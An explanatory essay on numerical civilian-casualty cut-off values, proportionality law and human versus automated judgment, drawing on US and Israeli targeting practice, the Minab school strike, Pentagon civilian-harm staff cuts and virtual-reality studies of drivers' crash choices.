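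A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. It found that the failure "went beyond negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Within days of the attack, two American officials had told Reuters that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). The officials who spoke later said that the Pentagon's report had been all but complete for months. The Straits Times reported in October that senior officials wanted to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Until the Pentagon publishes it, the account of what went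 wrong in the targeting process depends largely on anonymous sources.

### What software changes

Software can do most of the steps from Level 1 to Level 5. It can draw a radius on a map, find the buildings inside it, calculate their floor area, look up the population density and multiply. The Joint Chiefs designed the method to work with or without such tools, and assigned their targeting staff to oversee the tools' development. They also warned that automated results depend on accurate positions for every object on the no-strike list, and that coordinates from some coarser satellite images are not precise enough.

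In the worked example, an error of nine metres in the position of the flats would put them outside the 70-metre radius and end the analysis at Level 4. An analyst looking at a photograph might notice that the outline on the screen did not match the building. Software that takes the coordinates from a database would do the calculation correctly but use the wrong position. Automation prevents arithmetic mistakes and saves time, but it does not improve the input data, and commanders may be tempted to use the time saved to approve more targets instead of checking each one more carefully.

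Something like this may have happened before the Minab strike. Central Command used Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 data sources and recommends targets. According to the officials, it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence, although the officials did not know why. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error.

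Both accounts could be true. The software may have done what the contract required while its users assumed it did more, and nobody checked the site's classification. Palantir has since added a function that searches the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. This is a more promising use of automation than speeding up the formula, because it addresses the misidentification of targets, which the Joint Chiefs blamed for most incidents. But the function can only find contradictions in data it receives, so the analyst's remarks from 2019 would have helped only if someone had connected the system that held them.

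### Does anyone check the predictions?

A military staff could test its casualty estimates by comparing predicted casualties with actual ones across many strikes. Critics of the American method want the Pentagon to do this and correct the model where it is wrong. The trade publication Defense Daily quotes one argument that both sides of the debate would benefit. If the model overestimates casualties, correcting it would give commanders more freedom to act, and if it underestimates them, the error would be fixed.

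The Pentagon responds that the process is rigorous and that staff routinely update it with analysis of weapons and strikes, Defense Daily reports. The Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction partly supports this. In it, they listed technical changes based on lessons from operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya, and wrote that the data behind the method came from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. Their footnote about misidentified targets also shows that someone had studied the causes of past incidents.

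These updates do not necessarily test the casualty estimate. Weapons tests measure how far fragments fly and how much blast a wall withstands, but they cannot show whether 5 people per 1,000 square feet is right for flats in a particular city, or whether one person in four is a good assumption for the outer half of the radius. The Level 5 procedure in the 2015 instruction ends when analysts compare the estimate with the cut-off value, with no later step to compare it with the number of people who were hurt.

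Such a comparison would be fairly simple to calculate. Suppose planners estimated 8 casualties for each of 100 strikes, or 800 in total, and investigators later found 1,600. If the densities were correct, the planners could double the factor. Collecting the data would be much harder. Aircraft crews cannot see bodies under a collapsed building, and a force with no troops on the ground may have to rely on hospitals, relatives and journalists for its figures.

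An audit's results also depend on which strikes it covers. An audit limited to Level 5 would miss every target that analysts had rated "low" at an earlier level, where expected casualties were in practice zero. If one of 1,000 such strikes killed 100 civilians and the rest killed none, the average would be 0.1 deaths per strike, which might look like a small error in the model even though a single mistake had caused all the deaths. To find such mistakes, investigators would have to examine why the staff chose each target and how old their information was, as well as the formula's prediction.

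## Proportionality and the numerical cut-off value

An officer who has a casualty estimate still does not know whether the strike is lawful. In the opening case, the estimate might be eight and the cut-off value ten, so the officer may decide without asking a superior. The officer must then judge whether eight civilian casualties are too many for this target under the rule of proportionality, which contains no numbers.

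### The legal test

States wrote the proportionality rule into the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts that lawyers usually call Additional Protocol I. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States signed the treaty but has not ratified it, and Israel never signed. The rule still binds both as customary law, the practices that states follow because they accept them as legally required. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who compiled the customary rules for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), found that the rule also applies in civil wars.

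The words "concrete and direct" limit what an attacker may count as a benefit. The officer may count disrupting the attack the enemy commander is organising, but not a vague hope that bombing will discourage the enemy population.

Article 57 requires planners and commanders to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must not launch an attack whose expected harm would be excessive, and must cancel or suspend one if this becomes apparent later. An officer who learns that the ground-floor nursery is open that morning therefore has a legal duty to reconsider.

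An ICRC report on a meeting of experts treats precautions and proportionality as separate conditions, and an attack that harms civilians is lawful only if it meets both. Suppose a large bomb would cause eight civilian casualties and a smaller one, just as likely to kill the enemy commander, would cause two. An officer who chooses the large bomb when the smaller one is available breaks the law, even if eight casualties would not be excessive for this target.

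Proportionality matters only if the target is lawful, according to *Proportionality*, a reference page from the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE. No military advantage can justify a strike aimed at the families themselves.

Criminal liability has a higher threshold. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, covers attackers who know that the harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage. A strike can therefore breach the rule of proportionality without being a war crime under that provision.

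### The reasonable commander

In 2003, judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, for crimes during the siege of Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. Lawyers often call this the reasonable commander standard. Courts do not ask whether the attacker personally thought the harm acceptable, and they do not judge by the number of people who died.

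Before the 2017 strike on the house in Mosul, bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the officer who approved the strike did not know that more than 100 civilians were inside. Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who investigated, concluded that the officer would have refused if he had known. Whether Additional Protocol I would have made the strike illegal depends on whether the officer's ignorance was reasonable, though Defense Daily took the view that it would not have. The information that Central Command received beforehand conflicted on whether the risk to civilians was high, and Article 57 requires attackers to do what is feasible to find out.

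The standard also applies to each attack separately. Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* (2026), from the United States Military Academy, makes this point against judging a whole campaign by the ratio of civilians to fighters killed. In December 2023, a reporter asked the Israeli military spokesman Jonathan Conricus about Israel's assessment that it had killed two Palestinian civilians for every Hamas fighter, and he called the ratio "tremendously positive". JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) acknowledges that he may have meant the proportionality of the war as a whole, which is a separate legal question.

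Suppose 100 strikes each kill one fighter, and together they kill 200 civilians. Each strike might have killed two civilians, or 99 might have killed none and the last one might have killed 200. The ratio of civilians to fighters killed is two to one either way, but the strike that killed 200 would need a far greater military advantage to be lawful than a strike that killed two.

### Lives and military advantage have no common unit

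Expected casualties are counted in people, but the military advantage might be a destroyed bridge, a delayed offensive or the death of a commander who is replaced the next day. To calculate whether eight casualties are excessive, someone would have to decide how many lives a bridge is worth. Philosophers call values that share no unit incommensurable. A driverless car's planner mostly avoids this difficulty because it compares one injury with another, but it faces a milder version when it weighs danger to pedestrians against progress towards the destination.

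A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably value military advantage and civilian injuries differently, and that even commanders with different training might disagree in close cases. It proposed relying on the judgment of a reasonable military commander, which settles whose judgment counts but gives the commander no method for reaching it. This standard also takes the perspective of the people who launch attacks rather than those who live near the targets.

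During a training course in April 2007, before he deployed to Iraq, the army lawyer Wright asked a panel whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" meant. The panelists were an Israeli military legal planner, an ICRC legal adviser and a prominent American commentator. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was merely unreasonable. Eight casualties in a strike on a mid-level commander might not shock anyone's conscience but could still be unreasonable, so the experts might have given an officer opposite advice about the same strike.

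Boogaard (2019), in *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, discusses the image of a scale that weighs expected harm against advantage. The image assumes that both have a weight. It also makes a single additional casualty decisive whenever the two sides are nearly level, whereas "excessive" ordinarily suggests a clear surplus.

Planners can sometimes express the military advantage as a number of lives saved. If the enemy commander's attack would kill 40 civilians and the strike has an even chance of preventing it, the strike saves 20 lives on average and causes eight casualties. Even then, the Protocol does not specify an acceptable ratio or make clear how much weight an attacker may give to the lives of its own soldiers. Many advantages cannot be converted this way, because nobody can predict how many people will live or die if an army loses a bridge.

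Some comparisons are clear even without a common unit. Killing 100 civilians to hit one sentry is plainly excessive, and accidentally breaking a window while stopping a massacre is plainly not. In less extreme cases, reasonable commanders can disagree, and the law allows a range of answers.

### What a cut-off value decides

Nobody can calculate whether a strike is proportionate, so armed forces use a cut-off value to decide who makes that judgment. The value has no effect on whether the strike is lawful. The invented cases below use a cut-off value of 10, as in the opening case.

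| Target | Casualty estimate | Who decides | Is the strike lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rocket crew about to fire on a crowded town | 12 | A superior | Probably, if there is no safer way to stop it |
| An enemy commander who will drive off alone in two hours | 8 | The officer | Probably not, because waiting would spare the residents |
| An off-duty army clerk asleep at home | 8 | The officer | Probably not, because eight casualties seem excessive for a clerk |
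| A school that an old database lists as a barracks | 0 | The officer | No, if the planners could feasibly have discovered the mistake |

The officer has authority in the last three cases, but military authority does not permit anyone to break the law of war. The superior who receives the first case must apply the same legal test that the officer would have applied. The superior knows more about the campaign and perhaps has more time, but seniority does not provide a method for weighing lives against a rocket crew.

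In practice, staff can still come to treat the number as permission. If they estimate 12 casualties, they have a strong reason to look for a smaller bomb or a different hour, because they can then avoid calling headquarters. That incentive disappears once the estimate falls to nine, although the law still requires them to reduce the harm to two if they can. An officer under pressure may also reason that superiors who chose ten must have considered ten casualties acceptable. But the superiors chose it without knowing which targets would come up, so their choice is no evidence that nine casualties are justified in a strike on the clerk.

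The effect grows with the number of strikes. If officers order 200 strikes and expect eight casualties from each, they expect 1,600 casualties altogether, without any decision having reached a higher authority.

A cut-off value comes closest to settling proportionality itself when superiors set different numbers for different targets. A single number for all targets reflects only casualties, whereas a low value for ordinary fighters and a high one for a famous leader also reflect a judgment about how much each target is worth. American commanders have used a list of such values.

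### From Mullah Omar to the end of the American values

The fullest account of how the American cut-off values began comes from Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who headed the operations cell for Predator drones at the start of the war in Afghanistan. He told Defense Daily in 2021 that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, commanders treated proportionality as a matter of judgment and sometimes left it to a tank commander or a pilot.

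On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war, an armed Predator found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. Gersten said that Lieutenant General Chuck Wald, who commanded the air operation, wanted to fire as Omar walked to his car. A lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida objected that four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten's team had watched the group for three days and believed the four were bodyguards, but could not prove it. Omar drove away, and the drone lost him.

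Drones had created this situation by showing the target to people far from the battlefield, who had time to object. Several months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. In Gersten's retelling, the aim was to let a general announce a value of six, count four bystanders and go ahead without the lawyers being able to stop him. The dispute over the four people would no longer have mattered, because the strike would have been within the limit even if all of them were civilians.

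By this account, the value was meant from the beginning to permit strikes and to answer objections to them, rather than to draw attention to the people they might kill. Gersten was speaking two decades after the events and resented the lawyers' influence, so his view of the motive may be one-sided. A senior commander could also have wanted a number to restrain subordinates. The same value does both, since it lets an officer proceed when the estimated deaths fall below it and restricts the officer when they exceed it.

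*The New York Times* reported in July 2003 that commanders in the invasion of Iraq had needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any airstrike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them.

The term "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" was in use by 2011. The value varied with the target. According to Gersten, it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. During much of Barack Obama's presidency, the cut-off was zero for most targets, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. A cut-off of zero was strict because, under the 2015 method, analysts rounded their totals up, so an estimate of 0.2 casualties counted as one and the decision went to a superior.

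Gersten later served as a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. He said he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15, and that Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best.

The Pentagon removed the values from its doctrine in 2018. The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) describes the American system as abandoned. A Pentagon spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful".

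### Did the numbers protect anyone?

Chris Woods, the director of the British monitoring group Airwars, argued that officers who fight from the air are too far from the population to understand the harm they cause, and that a numerical cut-off value forces them to consider it. He also said there was strong evidence that civilian harm falls when commanders set a low value, such as one or five, and that it can get out of control when the value is high.

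The war against Islamic State fits this pattern, since Airwars counted far more civilian deaths in 2017, under looser rules, than in 2016. But the hardest fighting, in the densely populated cities of Mosul and Raqqa, also took place in 2017. Commanders may raise the cut-off value because they expect such battles, which would kill more civilians even under the old value. To separate the effect of the value from that of the fighting, researchers would need to compare similar strikes under different values, but the records they need are mostly secret.

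Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights from 2016 to 2018, made the more modest claim that a cut-off value forces commanders to discuss, before a campaign starts, how much civilian harm they will accept. This discussion is useful even if a particular estimate is wrong, but commanders could skip it by copying the value from the last war.

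Gersten's record of unanimous approvals cannot show whether the Pentagon is right that the values were useless, because it omits strikes that officers abandoned or changed instead of submitting for approval. Suppose 100 possible strikes exceed the value. Officers abandon 40 because they do not want to defend them, change 30 until the estimate is low enough, and submit the other 30. If the superior approves all 30, the approval rate is 100 percent, even though the value affected the other 70 strikes. We don't know how many strikes American officers abandoned or changed in this way.

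David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who had directed the air operations centre in 2001, told Defense Daily that the zero value was far stricter than the Geneva Conventions required, and that it prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He added that if the law forbade every strike likely to kill civilians, fighters would surround themselves with civilians for protection.

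Deptula is right that the law permits some strikes that are nearly certain to kill civilians. But a zero value still allowed those strikes with approval, which by Gersten's account was always given. The drawback was therefore delay, which could matter a great deal when a target was about to move. Gersten said that discussions took hours when there was time, and that officers used their own judgment when there was not. Deptula was also right that prolonged wars kill civilians, but he did not estimate how many deaths the delays had caused.

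Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who later advised the Dutch organisation PAX, thought the values served little purpose because nobody checked the estimates against the actual deaths. When he worked on targeting for Iraq in 2003, the planners relied on old census figures. He thought a broader practice of civilian harm mitigation, including staff who track casualties and investigate strikes, had replaced the values by 2021. Woods said he might have worried less about losing the values if the military had properly measured the harm it caused, but he did not believe it did.

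### Israel's reported limits in Gaza

Israel has not published any limits for its war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and the public figures come from journalists. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Two of them said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter marked by a program called Lavender, and that it had earlier allowed none in attacks on such fighters. According to the article, the army had on several occasions authorised strikes on battalion or brigade commanders that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians.

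For a longer investigation published in December 2024, *New York Times* reporters examined dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymously. They described an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian casualties. They had sometimes accepted up to five and rarely ten or more.

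The newspaper also reported that an order of 8 October allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, which would have permitted 25 strikes a day at the maximum of 20 civilians per strike. The military lifted this limit two days later. In November it halved the number of civilians officers could endanger in a strike on a low-ranking fighter who posed no immediate threat.

The two investigations agree on a figure of about 20, although some of the same people may have spoken to both. The Israeli military rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It described Lavender as a database for checking intelligence, and said its procedures required the advantage and expected civilian harm to be assessed individually for each target. In response to *The New York Times*, it acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but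 said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. A senior officer told the newspaper that the leadership had believed Israel's existence was at risk.

Both sides could be right about the number and still disagree about how officers used it. If officers judged each strike separately, as the military said, the figure of 20 determined only who could approve the strike. If they treated any strike within the limit as approved, the figure replaced the legal judgment. One *+972* interviewee said he spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender, mainly to check that it was a man. That is too little time to weigh a particular family's expected deaths against the value of a particular fighter. But this is one person's account of the early weeks, and it does not establish how officers reviewed other strikes.

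The reported limits also depended on rank. An army that sets the limit at 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter and more than 100 for a senior commander has decided in advance how many deaths each category of target justifies. The limit may be too high for an individual fighter who, for instance, has not taken part in any operation for months, and only the officer on duty is in a position to notice.

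In *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, Lattimer (2023) judged that the October 2023 strike on the Jabalia refugee camp, which Israel said it had aimed at a Hamas commander, indicated a tolerance for civilian casualties "multiples greater" than the American one in the war against Islamic State. A single strike is limited evidence for a whole campaign, but the reported limits also suggest a greater Israeli tolerance. The reported Israeli limit of 20 for a junior fighter is far above the American value of zero for most targets. The American figures reached 15 on request and 30 for bin Laden, so the largest difference concerns ordinary fighters.

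### American rules in the Iran war

Without cut-off values, the rules of engagement still limit who may order a strike. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* explains that these rules combine national policy, the conditions of the operation and the law of war. A government can loosen the first two, but every order must still comply with the law. A cut-off value is a matter of policy, so a defense secretary can abolish it without changing what counts as excessive under the law.

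Hegseth has campaigned against restrictive rules since he took office. In a speech to generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, he promised no more "overbearing rules of engagement". On 2 March 2026, three days into the war with Iran, he complained about "stupid rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed out that he had also replaced the senior lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that analysed the civilian surroundings of targets.

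In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reported that, according to more than a dozen current and former national security officials, the administration had lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Lowering the level of authorisation has the same effect as raising a cut-off value, because it lets less senior people decide. The officials gave no numbers.

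Outsiders have had to infer the rest. Mark Nevitt, a former Navy lawyer, told WBUR's *Is the U.S. fighting a war without rules?* (2026) that senior leaders had probably approved the torpedo attack on the Iranian frigate *Dena* beforehand, but he could not be sure because he no longer had a security clearance. In the Los Angeles Times' *Americans deserve answers about civilian casualties in Iran* (2026), a former civilian protection adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs suggested that reports of civilian deaths might have multiplied because intelligence was bad, targeting decisions were poor, or commanders now accepted more risk to civilians. A published limit would at least let the public check the last explanation.

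No limit on expected casualties would have stopped the school strike in Minab if the planners believed the building was purely military. The legal dispute therefore centres on the duty to verify targets. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thought the UN investigators could have said more to make a convincing case for their finding of war crimes. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) were still working through the available evidence on the strike's legality in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

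### The staff who replaced the numbers

In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan for civilian harm mitigation and response, which put specialists in the regional commands. They watched buildings to find out who used them, estimated how many civilians were nearby and asked whether a smaller bomb would be enough, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Bowman, 2026). They can catch a mistaken target, which a cut-off value cannot. They can also object to a strike with an estimate of two civilian deaths when the estimate could be reduced to zero.

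Early in 2025, Hegseth asked the top commanders whether to cut the programme by 65 percent, reduce it to a small central office or abolish it. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that nine chose the smallest cut and two rejected all three options. Central Command wanted to keep its 16 specialists and said it needed at least nine, but it had one by the start of the Iran war. The total across the military had fallen from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time.

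Published counts differ. Bowman gives a starting figure of more than 150. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, describe a fall from 40 people to nine, perhaps because they counted a different group. All three accounts describe a cut of more than three-quarters.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported on the programme in May 2026. The 2022 plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. The department had made progress on all the objectives by February 2025, but it completed none of them by the deadline. Slow hiring and weak guidance from the steering committee had caused delays even before the change of policy. Then two senior officials proposed shrinking or abolishing the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the services and commands had already stopped funding a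 shared database and lost many of the staff.

The Inspector General concluded that the department may not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. He recommended a plan to ensure compliance. The under secretary for policy disagreed that one was needed and said the department would finish reviewing the policy by the end of 2026. As Thompson and colleagues note, the policy formally still stands, but the department may lack the people to carry it out.

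The loss of the database also affects the old argument over cut-off values. Garlasco objected that nobody compared predicted deaths with actual ones, and the database would have collected reports of harm in a standard form. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon had meanwhile developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work.

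The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Most died in two strikes during the air campaign in Yemen. Central Command had warned Hegseth in writing that staff cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The deaths do not prove that the cuts were to blame, since earlier administrations with more staff also had disastrous strikes.

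In April 2026, the under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff. Bowman reported in late August that Hegseth had not yet approved the plan. The United States also did not attend a Brussels meeting of the international group on civilian harm that it had helped to found. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* quotes an earlier Pentagon statement that the department considers civilian protection in all phases of planning.

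In late 2026, no cut-off value was publicly known to be in force in the American armed forces. In the last official statement on such values, Howard said in 2021 that the military had stopped using them in 2018. The current version of the estimation method is not public and the rules of engagement are classified, so a commander could have set a cut-off for the Iran war without outsiders learning of it. Israel's current limits, if it has any, are also secret.

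## What drivers and commanders do when they decide in the moment

Critics of pre-set tradeoffs usually want a person to decide instead, but "human judgment" can mean several things. A reflex begins before the person has thought about it, as when a driver stamps on the brake. Discretion under time pressure is a choice someone makes within seconds or minutes with the information at hand, as when an officer must decide whether to strike an enemy commander who is about to drive away. Deliberation with advice takes hours or weeks and draws on lawyers, intelligence analysts and weapons specialists. A fair comparison sets each pre-set tradeoff against the kind of judgment it would replace.

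### A driver's last second

Suppose a person is driving past the parked vans at 50 kilometres an hour when the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. The car covers that distance in less than 0.9 seconds. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice the pedestrian and press the brake, the car hits the pedestrian at full speed. At 30 kilometres an hour the car takes 1.4 seconds to cover the distance, so the same driver still brakes too late. To stop in time from 30 kilometres an hour, a driver would have to react within about 0.9 seconds. The automated car in the earlier example reacts in 0.3 seconds and stops comfortably from that speed.

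The 1.5 seconds is an assumption about an alert driver who is not expecting a hazard, and real drivers vary widely. Still, few people could compare the pedestrian's danger with the cyclist's in the time available. The driver may swerve, but that would be a reflex and hardly a judgment, and it would endanger the cyclist without anyone having decided to.

Drivers exercise real judgment a little earlier than the last second before a crash. Someone who notices the vans, thinks of children and eases off the accelerator has several seconds to do so. In an automated vehicle, the weight that the motion planner gives to progress replaces this decision. An attentive driver compares much better with the software at this stage than in the last second.

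### Choosing whom to hit in a simulator

Researchers cannot stage fatal crashes, so they have put people in virtual cars. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) tested 105 people, mostly university students and visitors to a philosophy conference. Each participant wore a headset and sat at the wheel of a virtual car on a suburban road. Obstacles emerged from fog in the two lanes ahead, and the participant pressed an arrow key to choose a lane. The obstacles included people, animals and objects, and sometimes one lane was empty. Participants had four seconds to choose in some trials and one second in others.

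The empty lane let the researchers count mistakes, since nobody would deliberately hit the only obstacle on the road. They also fitted a model that assigned each obstacle a single number, its value of life, and checked how often the model correctly predicted which obstacle people would spare.

| | Four seconds | One second |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the only obstacle although the other lane was empty | 2.8 percent | 12.0 percent |
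| Choices that the model predicted correctly | 91.6 percent | 80.8 percent |
| Tendency to stay in the starting lane | Small | None found |

With one second to decide, people made about four times as many mistakes and chose less consistently. Their values may not have changed. If slips of the finger were equally likely in every trial, they alone would lower the model's accuracy from about 92 to about 84 percent, which is most of the drop. Sütfeld and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not separate muddled preferences from simple errors. They concluded that under high time pressure an algorithm's decision can be largely preferable to a person's. The experiment supports the view that an algorithm would carry out a choice more reliably, but it does not show that the algorithm's weights are right.

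A model with five values predicted people's choices about as well as one with a separate value for every obstacle. The five values were for an empty lane, objects, animals, single humans and groups. The detailed model gave a boy a higher value than a man, which meant a 65.5 percent chance that people would spare the boy. But the researchers did not find that such distinctions between individuals improved the predictions.

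Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues ran a larger study of 189 people, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017; journal version 2019). When one adult stood in one lane and two or six in the other, only seven participants hit the larger group. Twelve did so when the choice was between one and four. Participants also tended to spare younger people, and the researchers included kneeling adults to check that height alone did not explain this.

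In another part of the study, participants could save a group on the road by driving onto the pavement and hitting one person there. German law punishes driving on the pavement, and the researchers expected people to have absorbed the rule, but most drove onto it anyway. The choices best fitted a simple model in which people switched to the pavement once three or more people were on the road. Most participants therefore did not follow the German ethics commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people.

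Participants could also save a group by driving off a cliff. A switch to self-sacrifice between four and five people on the road fitted their choices best, and about half of the participants were consistently willing to sacrifice themselves for very few people. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, also found a surprisingly high willingness to self-sacrifice. The survey respondents who approved of self-sacrificing cars but did not want to buy one were less willing to sacrifice themselves. The difference might come from the situation, but participants also risked nothing by driving off a virtual cliff.

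### How far a simulator resembles a crash

The participants in these studies expected a dilemma. Sütfeld and colleagues gave them a practice run and used a rising sound to signal how much time was left. The car could not brake, although braking is the obvious response to a pedestrian in the road, and it could only make complete lane changes. The researchers said this was to force a clear choice. They thought even one second was much longer than a driver typically gets in such a crash, but did not measure this. The 12 percent mistake rate among people who knew what was coming is therefore probably lower than it would be among surprised drivers.

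The participants were also less certain of the outcomes than the researchers intended. Some of Faulhaber's participants said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone, and one drove into the group instead of over the cliff because he expected to cause only injuries. He was judging probability and severity, much as a motion planner does, but the researchers' count did not separate his choice from a selfish one.

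The choice between virtual reality and a text survey seems to matter much less for road dilemmas than for Thomson's Fat Man case. *Using Virtual Reality* describes an earlier experiment in which about 10 percent of people who read the Fat Man case as text chose to push the man off the bridge, compared with up to 70 percent in virtual reality. For road dilemmas, *How does the method change what we measure?* reports that the two methods gave much the same answers, although participants found it easier to imagine themselves in the more realistic version. This agreement is reassuring about surveys, but it also suggests that both methods capture what people think they should do, and neither can confirm what they would do when a real pedestrian appears.

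It is also uncertain which way time pressure shifts moral choices. In an experiment by Suter and Hertwig, people who had to answer within eight seconds were less willing to sacrifice one person for several in the hardest dilemmas than people who had to think for three minutes. Sütfeld's participants became slightly more reluctant to change lanes when they had more time, which suggests the opposite effect, but the scenarios differ too much to compare directly. A carmaker that wanted to copy human choices would have to decide whether to copy hurried or considered ones.

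### What experts accept as proportionate

An officer planning a strike often has time to deliberate that a driver lacks. If experience and training led officers to similar conclusions, that would be a strong argument for leaving proportionality judgments to them. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested whether officers reach similar conclusions.

Mandel, Skerker, de Wijze and other researchers asked three groups how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each of two military scenarios. The groups were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens. Neither the academics nor the officers reached a reasonable level of agreement. In both professions, Americans and non-Americans differed greatly in how much they agreed among themselves, according to the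 Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*.

In a survey, Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American ones. Journalists later reported higher limits from Gaza, but the survey took place before that war and asked officers about scenarios rather than actual orders. An officer's personal view may matter less once superiors have issued a limit.

The researchers concluded that proportionality protects civilians unreliably even when armies try to comply. To see why, suppose five officers consider the strike on the enemy commander and would accept at most 0, 3, 8, 15 and 40 civilian casualties. If the estimate is eight, three would order the strike and two would refuse, so the residents' survival would depend on which officer is on duty. A cut-off value of ten would not remove this difference, because eight is below it and all five would still have authority to decide.

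Sulitzeanu-Kenan described the difficulty as a missing coefficient, the number by which one would multiply military value to get the permitted number of casualties. He and his colleagues had hoped that experts could supply it, but they did not. The experts' disagreement is an argument against relying on a single officer, but it does not identify a better number. It also weakens the case for writing a number into a rule, because the rule would apply one contested answer everywhere.

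A survey also leaves out much of what happens in a real headquarters. Respondents had no current intelligence, no military lawyer to consult and no superior to answer to. Advice might bring officers' judgments closer together, or a forceful general might make everyone repeat his view. Amichai Cohen, a national security specialist at the institute, concluded from the results that the focus should be on the process before an attack and the investigation of harm afterwards. That way, outsiders can check whether officers verified the target and looked for a smaller bomb, even if nobody agrees on how many deaths are acceptable.

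Two years later, three of the researchers argued in *In Bello Proportionality* (de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022) that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. They proposed approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of rules or consequences. They were interpreting the earlier experiment and did not test whether its findings hold for other officers. Their proposal could encourage an officer to take the families in the building seriously, but two conscientious officers might still choose different numbers.

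### Watching a pickup truck in Somalia

More time does not help if people misread what they see. On 1 April 2018, Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam accepted a lift in a pickup truck in Somalia. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes how an American task force watched live video of the truck and recorded each "adult male" who got in or out. The team mistook the woman and child for a man, then launched a strike that killed them both.

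The team had spent months developing the target but rushed the attack. According to the Pentagon's investigation, some team members were inexperienced and confused. The investigators acknowledged the two deaths but found that the team had followed standard procedures. Luul's brother had driven past the truck shortly before the attack and, from a few metres away, recognised her at once in the passenger seat with Mariam on her lap. The Americans were watching from above and looking for men.

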